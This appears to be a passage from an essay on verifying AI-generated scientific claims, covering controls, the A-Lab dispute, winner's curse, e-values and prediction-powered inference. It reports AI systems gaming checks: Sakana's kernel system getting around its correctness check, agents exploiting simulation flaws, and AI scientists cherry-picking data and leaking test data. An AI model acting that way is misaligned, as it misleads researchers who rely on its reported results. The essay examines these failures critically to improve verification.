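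Of the 60 runs Chauhan had planned, 37 had not started, one had crashed and two had produced unreadable answers. Only two runs in familiar worlds were complete, so the results cannot show whether familiar laws misled the agents or the altered worlds were harder. One kind of world also contained a regularity that Chauhan had not intended, and the agents kept finding it. The proportions in the table are therefore rough, but the drag runs establish that a law can pass a test on unseen data and still be wrong.

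To test a mechanism, the chemist needs conditions under which the rival explanations predict different results. Eulig's regime-shift check uses the same idea. The chemist could heat a second sample for just as long but leave the impurity in. If the impurity blocks the ions, they should still move slowly in this sample, and if grain growth explains the improvement, they should move faster. Someone who only wants a better electrolyte can copy the heat treatment without this test. But they need to know the mechanism if they want to replace the long heating with a cheaper way of removing the impurity, because that would work only if the impurity was the problem.

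### What else a failed prediction may refute

In the altered gravity world the pattern was reversed. Four of five agents found the right form of law, with an exponent close to 2.3, but only one passed the prediction test. Chauhan thinks small errors in the laws' constants may have built up over many orbits. Anyone judging the laws only by their predictions would have rejected three that were right about the mechanism.

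The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument, which has this form:

1. A hypothesis H implies an observation O only together with other assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, for example about the instruments.
2. O does not occur.
3. So at least one of H, A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is false, but the experiment does not identify which.

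Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in air and in water. Newton's followers thought that light consisted of particles, and their theory implied that it would travel faster in water. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many physicists concluded that light could not consist of particles, but Duhem pointed out that the experiment counted only against the whole set of assumptions Newton's followers had used. A physicist might have matched the result by still treating light as particles but changing an assumption about how water acts on them.

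When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame another assumption instead of the theory. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, astronomers proposed a planet close to the sun, called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Astronomers could not have told from the two failed predictions alone which one was due to an unknown planet. But each proposed planet was a new claim that they could test by looking for it.

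The chemist can treat excuses for a failed test in the same way. Suppose the sample without the impurity conducts no better than before. A language model asked to defend its explanation will readily suggest that some of the impurity remained, that the electrodes touched the sample badly, or that the heating drove off lithium. Any of these may be true. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) lists measurement error, departures from the protocol and hidden confounding among the causes, other than a false theory, that can produce a contradiction. At Molecule.one, for instance, the first experiments failed because two ingredients were incompatible, but the reaction itself turned out to work.

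*Controls* are extra measurements that check the other assumptions separately. The chemist could use three:

- Measure a reference material whose conductivity is already known. A wrong reading would point to the instrument or the electrodes.
- Heat a sample for just as long with the impurity left in, to find out what the heating does by itself.
- Examine the treated sample under an electron microscope to confirm that the impurity has gone.

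Controls cannot check every assumption, but they can make a failed test stronger evidence against the explanation. Suppose the chemist starts out 50% confident in the explanation and 80% confident that the rest of the test is sound. If the explanation is right, conductivity will fail to rise only when something else has gone wrong, which is 20% of the time. Assume that conductivity never rises if the explanation is wrong. A failed test then lowers the chemist's confidence in the explanation from 50% to 17%. If controls have made the chemist 98% confident in the rest of the test, the same failure lowers it to 2%.

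It matters whether the chemist chooses the controls before or after seeing the result. Someone who looks for faults only when a result is unwelcome will find more faults in unwelcome results than in welcome ones, as happened with Painter's chromosome count.

### From the test to use

Even a sound test covers only the conditions tested. A researcher who adds a drug to cells in a dish chooses the concentration that reaches them. In a patient, the drug has to survive digestion and the liver, reach the right tissue in a sufficient dose, and do little harm elsewhere, perhaps for years. The laboratory may also have measured something other than the outcome patients care about. Ripasudil made retinal cells take up more beads, but that result doesn't show that it improves sight in people with macular degeneration.

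Engineering has the same gap between a prototype and a product in service. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it for kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. Language models can rewrite kernels to run faster, but many of the rewritten kernels do well in a benchmark and then fail in real applications, either because they suit the input sizes in the test and cannot handle the variety in a working system, or because they do not fit into existing software.

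A battery made with the chemist's electrolyte would have to work in winter, survive thousands of charges, and be mass-produced. Suppose an engineer runs 20 prototypes for a year and none fails. This does not rule out a yearly failure rate of 14%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures among 20 batteries is still 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. To rule out failure rates above 1% with the same confidence, the engineer would need about 300 prototypes without a failure, and the result would apply only to batteries built and used in the same way.

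Engineers often cannot wait for a product to age, so they speed up the ageing with heat. If the reactions that wear out a battery double in speed with every 10 °C, three months at 65 °C correspond to four years at 25 °C. This calculation relies on the mechanism claim that the same reactions do the damage at both temperatures. A different reaction might ruin the battery at 25 °C, and the accelerated test would miss it if that reaction were much slower than the others at 65 °C.

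So knowing the mechanism helps people decide how far a result will carry. Without it, each new set of conditions needs its own test.

### When the test itself is wrong

The best-known dispute about automated testing concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues introduced the lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (*Nature*, 2023). Software proposes a recipe for a predicted compound, and robots mix the powders, heat them and put the product in an X-ray instrument. The instrument records a diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models identify compounds from the pattern. A program then performs Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as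 possible.

In November 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence for these 41 and two more that the team had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds that differed from the predicted ones in a way the software had missed.

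The predictions gave every element its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The X-ray diffraction pattern of an ordered crystal may have a few more peaks than that of the disordered version, or peaks of different heights. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so the two patterns can look alike if the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons. A good match with the predicted pattern is then weak evidence for the new, ordered compound, because the known, disordered one would match about as well.

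Leeman and colleagues also criticized looking only for confirmation. If a chemist heats three elements together hoping to make a new compound, the product may be any of the known compounds those elements form, or a mixture of them. They argue that anyone who reports a new material has to explain why known ones do not account for the evidence equally well. The A-Lab had run real experiments and its robots had worked, but the step from measurement to conclusion was weak.

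In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported a manual reanalysis that outside reviewers had checked. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive because known compounds might have produced the same patterns. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

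The team kept its claim to have made 36 of its 57 targets but gave up the claim of scientific novelty, which had made the result so striking. Whether 36 is the right count depends on whether a disordered version of a predicted material counts as that material. The difference could matter a great deal to a chemist, because the positions of the atoms may affect how easily ions move between them.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) later tested predicted compounds from public databases under a stricter definition. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds and compared ordered and disordered models of the products with the X-ray data. Only three targets were previously unreported compounds that formed an ordered structure the databases listed as stable. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted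 one. Ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted crystals. The databases also disagreed about whether one compound was new. One labelled it "theoretical" although another already listed it as known, and the team found the original report only in a later search.

Automated identification remains difficult. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that the standard measure of fit in Rietveld refinement can mislead whether the score is good or bad. According to *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the A-Lab now uses software that ranks several possible sets of compounds for each diffraction pattern, and human experts then evaluate the result.

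A system that searches for high scores can also exploit a faulty test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing faster GPU kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speedups of 50 times or more on some operations. They reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the new code at least matched the standard code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that within days an outside reader had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company acknowledged that its system had in some cases found a way around the correctness check. It apologized and promised a revision.

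The benchmark was partly at fault. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 40 of its tasks were flawed. In their September 2025 paper, Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the flawed tasks. The system still produced faster code, but most of the apparent gain had come from weaknesses in the test. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also had to allow for such problems, and screened Sakana's published kernels for invalid ones before comparing its own with them.

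A small flaw in a test matters much more when a system searches for the highest score. Suppose 1% of the programs a system writes exploit a flaw, without being designed to, and appear 50 times faster, while the rest are at most twice as fast. A tester who picks one program at random will get a false result 1% of the time. A system that writes 300 programs and keeps the one with the highest score will get a false result 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Similarly, a chemist who measures a thousand electrolytes and reports the best reading may be reporting the effect of a loose wire, and should measure that electrolyte again on a fresh sample.

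### What should differ between the claimant and the tester

Repeating a test is most useful when the second test does not share the first one's errors. Suppose two tests each pass 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If their errors are independent, a claim with a 10% probability of being true rises to 64% after one pass and 97% after two. If instead most of the false passes come from a flaw common to both tests, so that 3% of false claims pass both, two passes raise the probability only to about 70%, which is little more than after one pass.

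*Replicability of Experiment*, by the philosopher John Norton, distinguishes repeating an experiment in the same laboratory from reproducing it elsewhere with equivalent procedures. But a second laboratory may use the same analysis software as the first, and the original laboratory can repeat the experiment with a different instrument. It is more useful to ask separately whether the data, the AI model, the instrument, the analyst and the institution changed.

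| What differs | Errors this can expose | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Chance patterns, and quirks of the first samples | A bias in how people collected both sets |
| Model | Mistakes peculiar to one AI model | Mistakes that models learned from similar text |
| Instrument | Faulty calibration, and differences the first method cannot detect | Faults in the sample |
| Analyst | Slips, and convenient choices in interpretation | Anything the data do not contain |
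| Institution | Local habits, contaminated supplies, an interest in the outcome | Assumptions that the whole field shares |

Which of these matters most depends on which error is most likely. A claim found by searching a dataset most needs new data. For the A-Lab, analysts at other institutions were able to expose the problem using the laboratory's own measurements. But analysts could not settle the four inconclusive compounds, because the X-ray patterns did not contain the necessary information. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore recommends independent measurements of a different kind for such laboratories.

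The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses the philosopher Ian Hacking's classic argument for changing the instrument. If two quite different kinds of apparatus show the same pattern of dots, it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to have produced it by mistake, since different instruments have different faults. The entry also mentions radio signals that scientists attributed to electric discharges in Saturn's rings after excluding faulty transmission, lightning and dust. Both Voyager spacecraft had observed the signals. Because the spacecraft were near-twins, their agreement made a defect in one of them unlikely but could not exclude a weakness in their common design.

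AI systems can remove a test's independence without anyone noticing. If one model proposes the explanation, writes the analysis program and interprets the readings, a single mistake can affect all three steps, and the measurement is the only part the model did not shape. A second model may make the same mistake, so the chemist should not count its agreement as a second test. It is better for a person or a different model to analyse the readings without knowing which samples contained the impurity or what anyone had predicted.

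Changing everything at once brings back Duhem's problem, because if the second result disagrees with the first, nobody will know which difference caused the disagreement. The chemist could first send half of the treated sample to another laboratory to measure with its own instrument. If the two readings agree, the other laboratory could then make its own samples from the written recipe, with and without the impurity. A disagreement at that stage would probably come from the recipe or the ingredients, since the two instruments had already given matching readings.

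## Choosing which claims to test

A language model can produce a hundred claims about the electrolyte in an afternoon, but the chemist has the resources to test only one with controls and a second laboratory. Most will go untested, at least for a while, so the chemist needs a way to choose among them.

### The shortage of tests

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists for a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for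 Science* (2026) that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most of the hypotheses in the backlog are false, leaving them untested does little harm to science.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas abundant and fairly cheap to produce, while refuting them is still slow and expensive. It concedes that most scientists already had plenty of ideas and found it harder to know which ones to pursue. Automated laboratories suit only some fields, and even in those fields cells need time to grow. Google DeepMind has an interest in this diagnosis because it builds these agents and wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, but researchers elsewhere have reached much the same conclusion. Cory-Wright,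 in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, also thinks the bottleneck has shifted from generating ideas to verifying and filtering them.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) write in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task has diverged from the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing does, but verification depends on human time. They think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely because people could check them in seconds.

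Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labor and time, which kept out some of the unreliable papers. Ma doubts that better models alone will restore this filter. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but somebody still has to verify each one. Developers also make verification harder than necessary. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

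### Why most positive results can be false

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, and a laboratory tests them all. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 50 true hypotheses, 40 will pass. About 48 of the 950 false ones will pass too, so even with a good test, fewer than half of the hypotheses that pass are true.

The laboratory can then repeat the test on the 88 or so hypotheses that passed. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, 32 true hypotheses and two or three false ones will pass again, so about 93% of those that pass both tests will be true. The repeat adds less than 9% to the number of tests, but the laboratory will miss 18 of the 50 true hypotheses because each failed one of the two tests.

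The base rate matters as much as the quality of the test. If only 0.5% of the hypotheses were true, four true ones and about 50 false ones would pass the first test, and a positive result would be right about 7% of the time. Nobody knows the base rate for most kinds of AI hypothesis, because the measured hit rates cover only a few narrow tasks. The base rate may fall as a model produces more ideas on one subject, if its best ideas tend to come first.

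A cheap check can raise the share of true hypotheses among those that go on to an expensive test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating ideas first by computation, then in small studies, then at full scale. Suppose a calculation passes 90% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones. It would cut the original 1,000 to 330, of which 45 are true. A laboratory that can run 100 tests would find about 11 true hypotheses if it chose at random from these 330, compared with four from the full list. The calculation would be a poor test by itself, because 86% of the hypotheses that pass it are false.

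### Why the top-scored candidates disappoint

The laboratory would probably ask the model to score the candidates and test the highest-scoring ones first. This usually finds better candidates than choosing at random, but their scores will tend to be too high. Each score combines a candidate's real quality with some error, and a candidate is more likely to rank first if the error raises its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

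*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect when nothing else biases the scores:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between candidates. The number κ is how many standard deviations the best score typically lies above the average. For scores that follow a bell curve, κ is about 1.5 with 10 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

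Suppose a model predicts the conductivity of electrolytes. Its predictions average 1.0 millisiemens per centimetre with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half of their variation reflects real differences between the electrolytes. The highest prediction among 10 candidates will be about 1.8, but that electrolyte's true conductivity will be about 1.4 on average. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest prediction will be about 2.6 and the true conductivity about 1.8. Searching more candidates finds a better electrolyte, but it also doubles the average overestimate from about 0.4 to 0.8.

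The bias grows when people keep only candidates that look like an improvement. Suppose a change to the recipe really lowers conductivity by one unit, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The chemist will accept the change only if the error exceeds one unit. In those cases the error averages about 1.5 units, so the change appears to raise conductivity by about half a unit on average.

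A model can be accurate overall and still be badly wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with noise-free data. The real outcome is best at some setting below the maximum and drops to zero at the maximum, but the model recommends the maximum. If the best setting is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts that the maximum will give 95% of the best possible outcome, when the actual result is zero. The chemist could face a similar problem if adding more of an ingredient speeds up the ions until the crystal structure collapses.

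Protein designers have run into this problem. Ding (2026) explains in *Scaling Science* that some design programs use a structure predictor both to create proteins and to score them, so the designs may become fitted to whatever the predictor scores highly. When the developers of one such program, BindCraft, screened candidates with AlphaFold 3, a substantial proportion of the model's positive predictions were false. In fields such as materials, Google DeepMind's researchers likewise treat the top-scoring candidates from their search agent AlphaEvolve as "leads, not final results".

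How much an inflated score matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who only has to pick the best option loses nothing from an inflated score if the right option still comes first. But a company deciding whether to build a factory for the new electrolyte needs to know how good it is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction for such cases. The chemist can also measure the electrolyte again, but must then report the new reading even if it is lower.

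### When a test is worth its cost

A test is useful for a decision if its result could change what someone does. Decision theorists calculate the value of information as

value of a test = expected payoff of the best decision after the result − expected payoff of the best decision now

and recommend the test if this exceeds its cost. Suppose a company could spend $200,000 on equipment that removes the chemist's impurity. If the impurity really does block the ions, the equipment will bring in $1 million. If not, it will bring in nothing. The investment therefore pays on average only if the claim is more than 20% likely to be true.

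At a probability of 10%, the company should not invest without a test. With the test used above, the claim would pass 12.5% of the time, and a pass would raise its probability to 64%. The investment would then be worth $640,000 − $200,000 = $440,000 on average. The test is therefore worth 12.5% of $440,000, or $55,000, and the company should run it if it costs less than that.

| Probability that the claim is true | Best decision without a test | Value of the test |
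|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not invest | $0 |
| 10% | Do not invest | $55,000 |
| 20% | Either | $120,000 |
| 40% | Invest | $50,000 |
| 60% | Invest | $0 |

The test is worth most when the investment decision is close. If the claim has a 1% chance of being true, even a pass would leave it too doubtful to justify investing. At 60%, the company should invest even if the claim fails the test. A more accurate test could still be worth paying for in either case. If several claims need the same laboratory, the chemist can subtract each test's other costs from its value, divide by the days it takes, and start with the highest result.

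People rarely know these payoffs, and Tomašev and colleagues caution that not all of science's goals have an economic value. A test may also inform decisions about other claims. Ding cites a materials synthesis study that used a model trained on old laboratory records, including those of failed experiments. The conditions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that people chose. A calculation limited to the claim being tested would have given those failed experiments no value.

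Leaving out time and budget can be equally misleading. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that goes out of control in most cancers. It produced 108 strategies overnight and discarded all but one. Weeks later she repeated the request, adding the time and budget limits of a PhD, and it returned no viable hypothesis. The first answer might still interest a larger laboratory, but she could not have finished the project within those limits.

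The opposite danger is choosing whatever is easiest to test. According to Gamble, about half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Codreanu thinks that AI could help score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but that weighing an easy, minor result against an expensive, important one will take human judgement.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

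A laboratory can also run fewer tests by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but this is risky with ordinary p-values. If the laboratory runs up to five independent tests of a false claim and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is 23%.

*E-values* let researchers stop testing early. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like the payout from a $1 bet that an effect exists. If there is no effect, the bet makes no money on average, however often the gambler reinvests the winnings, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 1 in 10. A researcher can therefore multiply the e-values from successive tests and accept that the effect exists when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate they will tolerate.

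POPPER, the system mentioned earlier that designs tests to falsify a hypothesis, uses this rule. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how one language-model agent proposes a test and another carries it out and reports a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 ÷ √p. Huang and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. Their published totals fit κ = 0.5 if the third round, which produced no p-value, counts as 0.5.

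| Round | What the agents tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70 and genes in the pathway are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Whether DNA variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the pathway | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Whether rare ZAP70 mutations accompany related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

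With α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10, so the agents could accept the hypothesis after the fourth round. Someone using ordinary p-values might have stopped after the second. To be able to stop at any time, the agents need more convincing results from each test. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10 by itself.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. If the main hypothesis is false, the effect that each test looks for must be absent too.
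2. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen. POPPER's design agent therefore sees the names and descriptions of the data columns, but not the data, when it chooses a test.
3. The decision to stop may depend only on results already in hand.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and produce interleukin-2, so tissues with many T cells will show high activity in both genes whether or not one regulates the other. The second test in the table could produce a low p-value for a false hypothesis, and the e-value would not correct for this. POPPER uses another language model to screen out irrelevant tests, but that model rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while people accepted 77%.

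Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. At α = 0.1, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses across three sets and detected 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, it wrongly accepted at least 30% in both sets about immune genes. But shuffling also destroys misleading correlations such as the one from T cells, so the error rate on real data could be higher.

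A 10% false-positive rate is high when few hypotheses are true. If POPPER were run on the 1,000 hypotheses from the earlier example, with 58% power and 10% false positives, it would accept 29 true ones and 95 false ones. It would therefore be useful for choosing which hypotheses to test in the laboratory, but a user who wanted to accept hypotheses without further testing would need a much stricter α. Huang and colleagues suggest that later versions could control the share of accepted hypotheses that are false.

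### Measuring some cases and predicting the rest

Sometimes a scientist wants to know something about a whole population, such as the average conductivity of 10,000 possible electrolytes. Measuring them all would take too long, and averaging a model's predictions would give the wrong answer if the model is biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the predictions with a small number of measurements:

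estimate = mean prediction for the unmeasured cases + mean of (measured − predicted) in the measured sample

Suppose the model predicts an average conductivity of 1.30 for the 10,000 electrolytes. The chemist makes and measures another 100, chosen at random from the same population, and they conduct 0.20 less than predicted on average. The estimate is 1.30 − 0.20 = 1.10. Its 95% confidence interval is

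estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the predictions ÷ N)

where n is the number of measured cases and N the number of unmeasured ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the predictions one of 0.8, the margin is 0.06. With the 100 measurements alone it would be about 0.17, and the chemist would need roughly 750 measurements to match the smaller margin. The predictions alone would have a margin of only 0.016, but around 1.30, which is wrong.

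Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to test whether cells chemically modify the disordered regions of proteins more often than other regions. They needed 316 measured cases to establish that cells do when they used AlphaFold's predictions, compared with 799 without them. When they used the predictions alone, they greatly overestimated the association. In a study of gene activity in yeast, the reduction was smaller, from 900 measured cases to 764.

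The method works even if nobody understands how the model makes its predictions, but the measured cases must come from the same population as the unmeasured ones, or differ from them in a way the researchers can correct for. If the chemist measured only the ten electrolytes with the highest scores, the winner's curse would make the model seem to overestimate the rest by more than it does. The model must also not have been trained on the measurements used to correct it. Otherwise, its errors will look too small and the confidence interval will be too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

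The basic method remains valid when the predictions are poor, but its confidence interval can be wider than the one from the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight that depends on how good they are. At a weight of zero, the estimate is the average of the measurements.

Testing a random sample suits general claims, such as the earlier one that the 990 electrolytes a network rejected all conduct poorly. If the chemist measures 60 of the 990 at random and all 60 conduct poorly, the chemist can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 990 conduct well. The network could still have missed nearly 50 good electrolytes, and the sample doesn't establish the conductivity of any particular electrolyte that wasn't measured.

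### Claims that nobody can test directly

Some tests would do as much damage as acting on a false claim. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a climate intervention proposed by AI. A full-scale trial would have to be run on the only planet we have, and the consequences could be irreversible.

Researchers can test parts of a claim even when they can't test the whole. Suppose an AI model proposes cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. A laboratory can measure how much light the particles reflect. Climate scientists can also compare the model's predictions with what happened after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put a large amount of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and temporarily cooled the planet by about half a degree. But one eruption is weak evidence about the effects of decades of spraying. If the researchers are 90% sure of each of three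 tested parts, and 60% sure that the parts will combine as expected on a global scale, they should be only about 44% sure of the whole claim (0.9³ × 0.6), assuming these uncertainties are independent.

In medicine, it is ethical to assign patients to treatments at random only while experts are unsure which treatment is better. Trials also need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make them harder to find by producing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Researchers can look for evidence in existing health records instead, but a drug can look worse than it is if doctors gave it mainly to their sicker patients.

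Simulations avoid these risks, but agents are good at exploiting their flaws, much as Sakana's system got around its correctness check. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations as filters, not as equal substitutes for experiments. They would do the same for new battery materials, some of which may be explosive or toxic. A chemist could first reject the candidates that are unstable in simulation, then make a few milligrams of the others behind a shield. The safety of a full-sized battery would remain a separate claim, because a larger battery loses heat more slowly.

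Other tests are safe but slow. A treatment for a chronic disease may take years to evaluate, and a drought-resistant crop has to grow through several seasons in different climates. The decision to run such a test should account for the benefits lost while waiting. People can reduce this loss by acting on a small scale while the test continues. For example, farmers could plant the new crop on a few fields each year, keep the old one on most of their land, and expand only if the harvests are good.

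A claim may also seem untestable because it is vague, like the theories that Popper and Feynman criticized. If nobody can say what measurement would count against it, even indirectly, no decision about the electrolyte should depend on it.

### Acting without a test

For small decisions, a separate test is often not worth the effort. Suppose the model suggests measuring the samples in a different order, and the change has a 30% chance of saving two hours. If it doesn't work, the chemist will notice and lose ten minutes going back to the old order. Trying it saves 29 minutes on average (0.3 × 120 − 0.7 × 10). Even a perfect test beforehand would save only another seven minutes on average (0.7 × 10), by preventing the expected loss, so the chemist should try the new order without testing it first.

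This reasoning holds only if the chemist would notice the mistake and could undo it. A programmer can restore the previous version of a file, but a chemist who dissolves the only sample cannot get it back. And if the new order let moisture into the later samples, the chemist might not notice and might publish the wrong conductivities.

A mistake may harm people other than the person who makes it. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies can profit from using AI output they have not verified while other people bear the risk. A chemist who adds untested values to a shared database saves an afternoon, but everyone who later relies on those values may lose much more. The decision about whether to test a claim should take those losses into account.

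Small losses also add up when an agent makes thousands of decisions. Checking every decision would cancel the savings, but the chemist could check a random 2% in full to estimate the overall error rate. If that rate began to rise, the chemist could stop relying on the agent.

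## What is required before a claim is published or a design is used

A chemist who keeps an untested claim in a notebook risks little more than their own time. Once the chemist publishes it, or a company builds a battery based on it, other people rely on the claim without having seen the evidence. Journals, regulators and engineers therefore set conditions for publishing a claim or using a design. People disagree about whether these conditions should be stricter when the claim comes from an AI system.

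### The same standard or a stricter one

The argument for holding human and AI claims to the same standard is that a measurement supports a claim equally well whether the claim came from a chemist or a language model, and that human reasoning is opaque too.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, accepts part of this argument, agreeing that scientists can justify a model's discovery without interpreting its internal activity. But readers also take much of any paper on trust, and Mo gives three reasons they can trust human authors. Scientists who give unreliable explanations lose their reputation, institutions can exclude those who commit misconduct, and anyone can ask an author follow-up questions. A model has no reputation to protect, and its answers may not describe how it reached its result.

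A journal can punish the person who submits a model's work, which gives that person a reason to check it. The threat helps less if an agent has run for a week and produced more analyses than anyone could review.

The doubt about a model's stated reasons matters only where readers use those reasons as evidence. If the chemist reports that conductivity doubled in the treated sample and stayed low in the control, another laboratory can repeat both measurements and ignore the model's account. But readers cannot check what a paper leaves out from the paper alone. Mo cites a study in which Luo and colleagues found that two open-source AI scientists chose favourable datasets, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and selected results after seeing them. These faults were easy to overlook in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them. Human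 scientists do such things too, which is a reason to want better records from everybody, but it is more reasonable to insist on them from agents because software can easily record its own steps.

Models may also share their errors. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. They then measured the hypotheses' similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models, compared with 0.72 between repeated answers from a single model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models, instead of all ten from one, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

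These figures compare models only with one another, so they do not show how much ten scientists who read the same paper would differ. Similar ideas may also all be good. But Bisht and colleagues argue that other people correct an individual scientist's biases by criticizing and repeating the work, and that asking more models is unlikely to provide the same correction.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories need to know whether an additive is safe to heat, and each asks its own chemist, who has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the chemists' errors are independent, about 50 laboratories will get the wrong answer, and the other 950 will contradict them. If all 1,000 ask one equally accurate model that always gives the same answer, there is a 5% chance that they will all be wrong, and no disagreement would reveal the error. This is a good reason to test answers that many people rely on. It does not follow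 that each laboratory should run a stricter test of its own, since one careful test could serve all 1,000.

Part of the dispute arises because "the same standard" can mean the same test or the same confidence after the test. Suppose 30% of a specialist's claims about electrolytes are true, but only 10% of a model's. Passing the earlier test, which has a likelihood ratio of 16, raises the probability of the specialist's claim to 87% and that of the model's claim to 64%. To bring the model's claim to 87%, the chemist would need a test with a likelihood ratio of about 62, or a second independent test. When people know how often each source has been right, the source with the worse record should therefore face the stricter test, whether it is a person or a machine.

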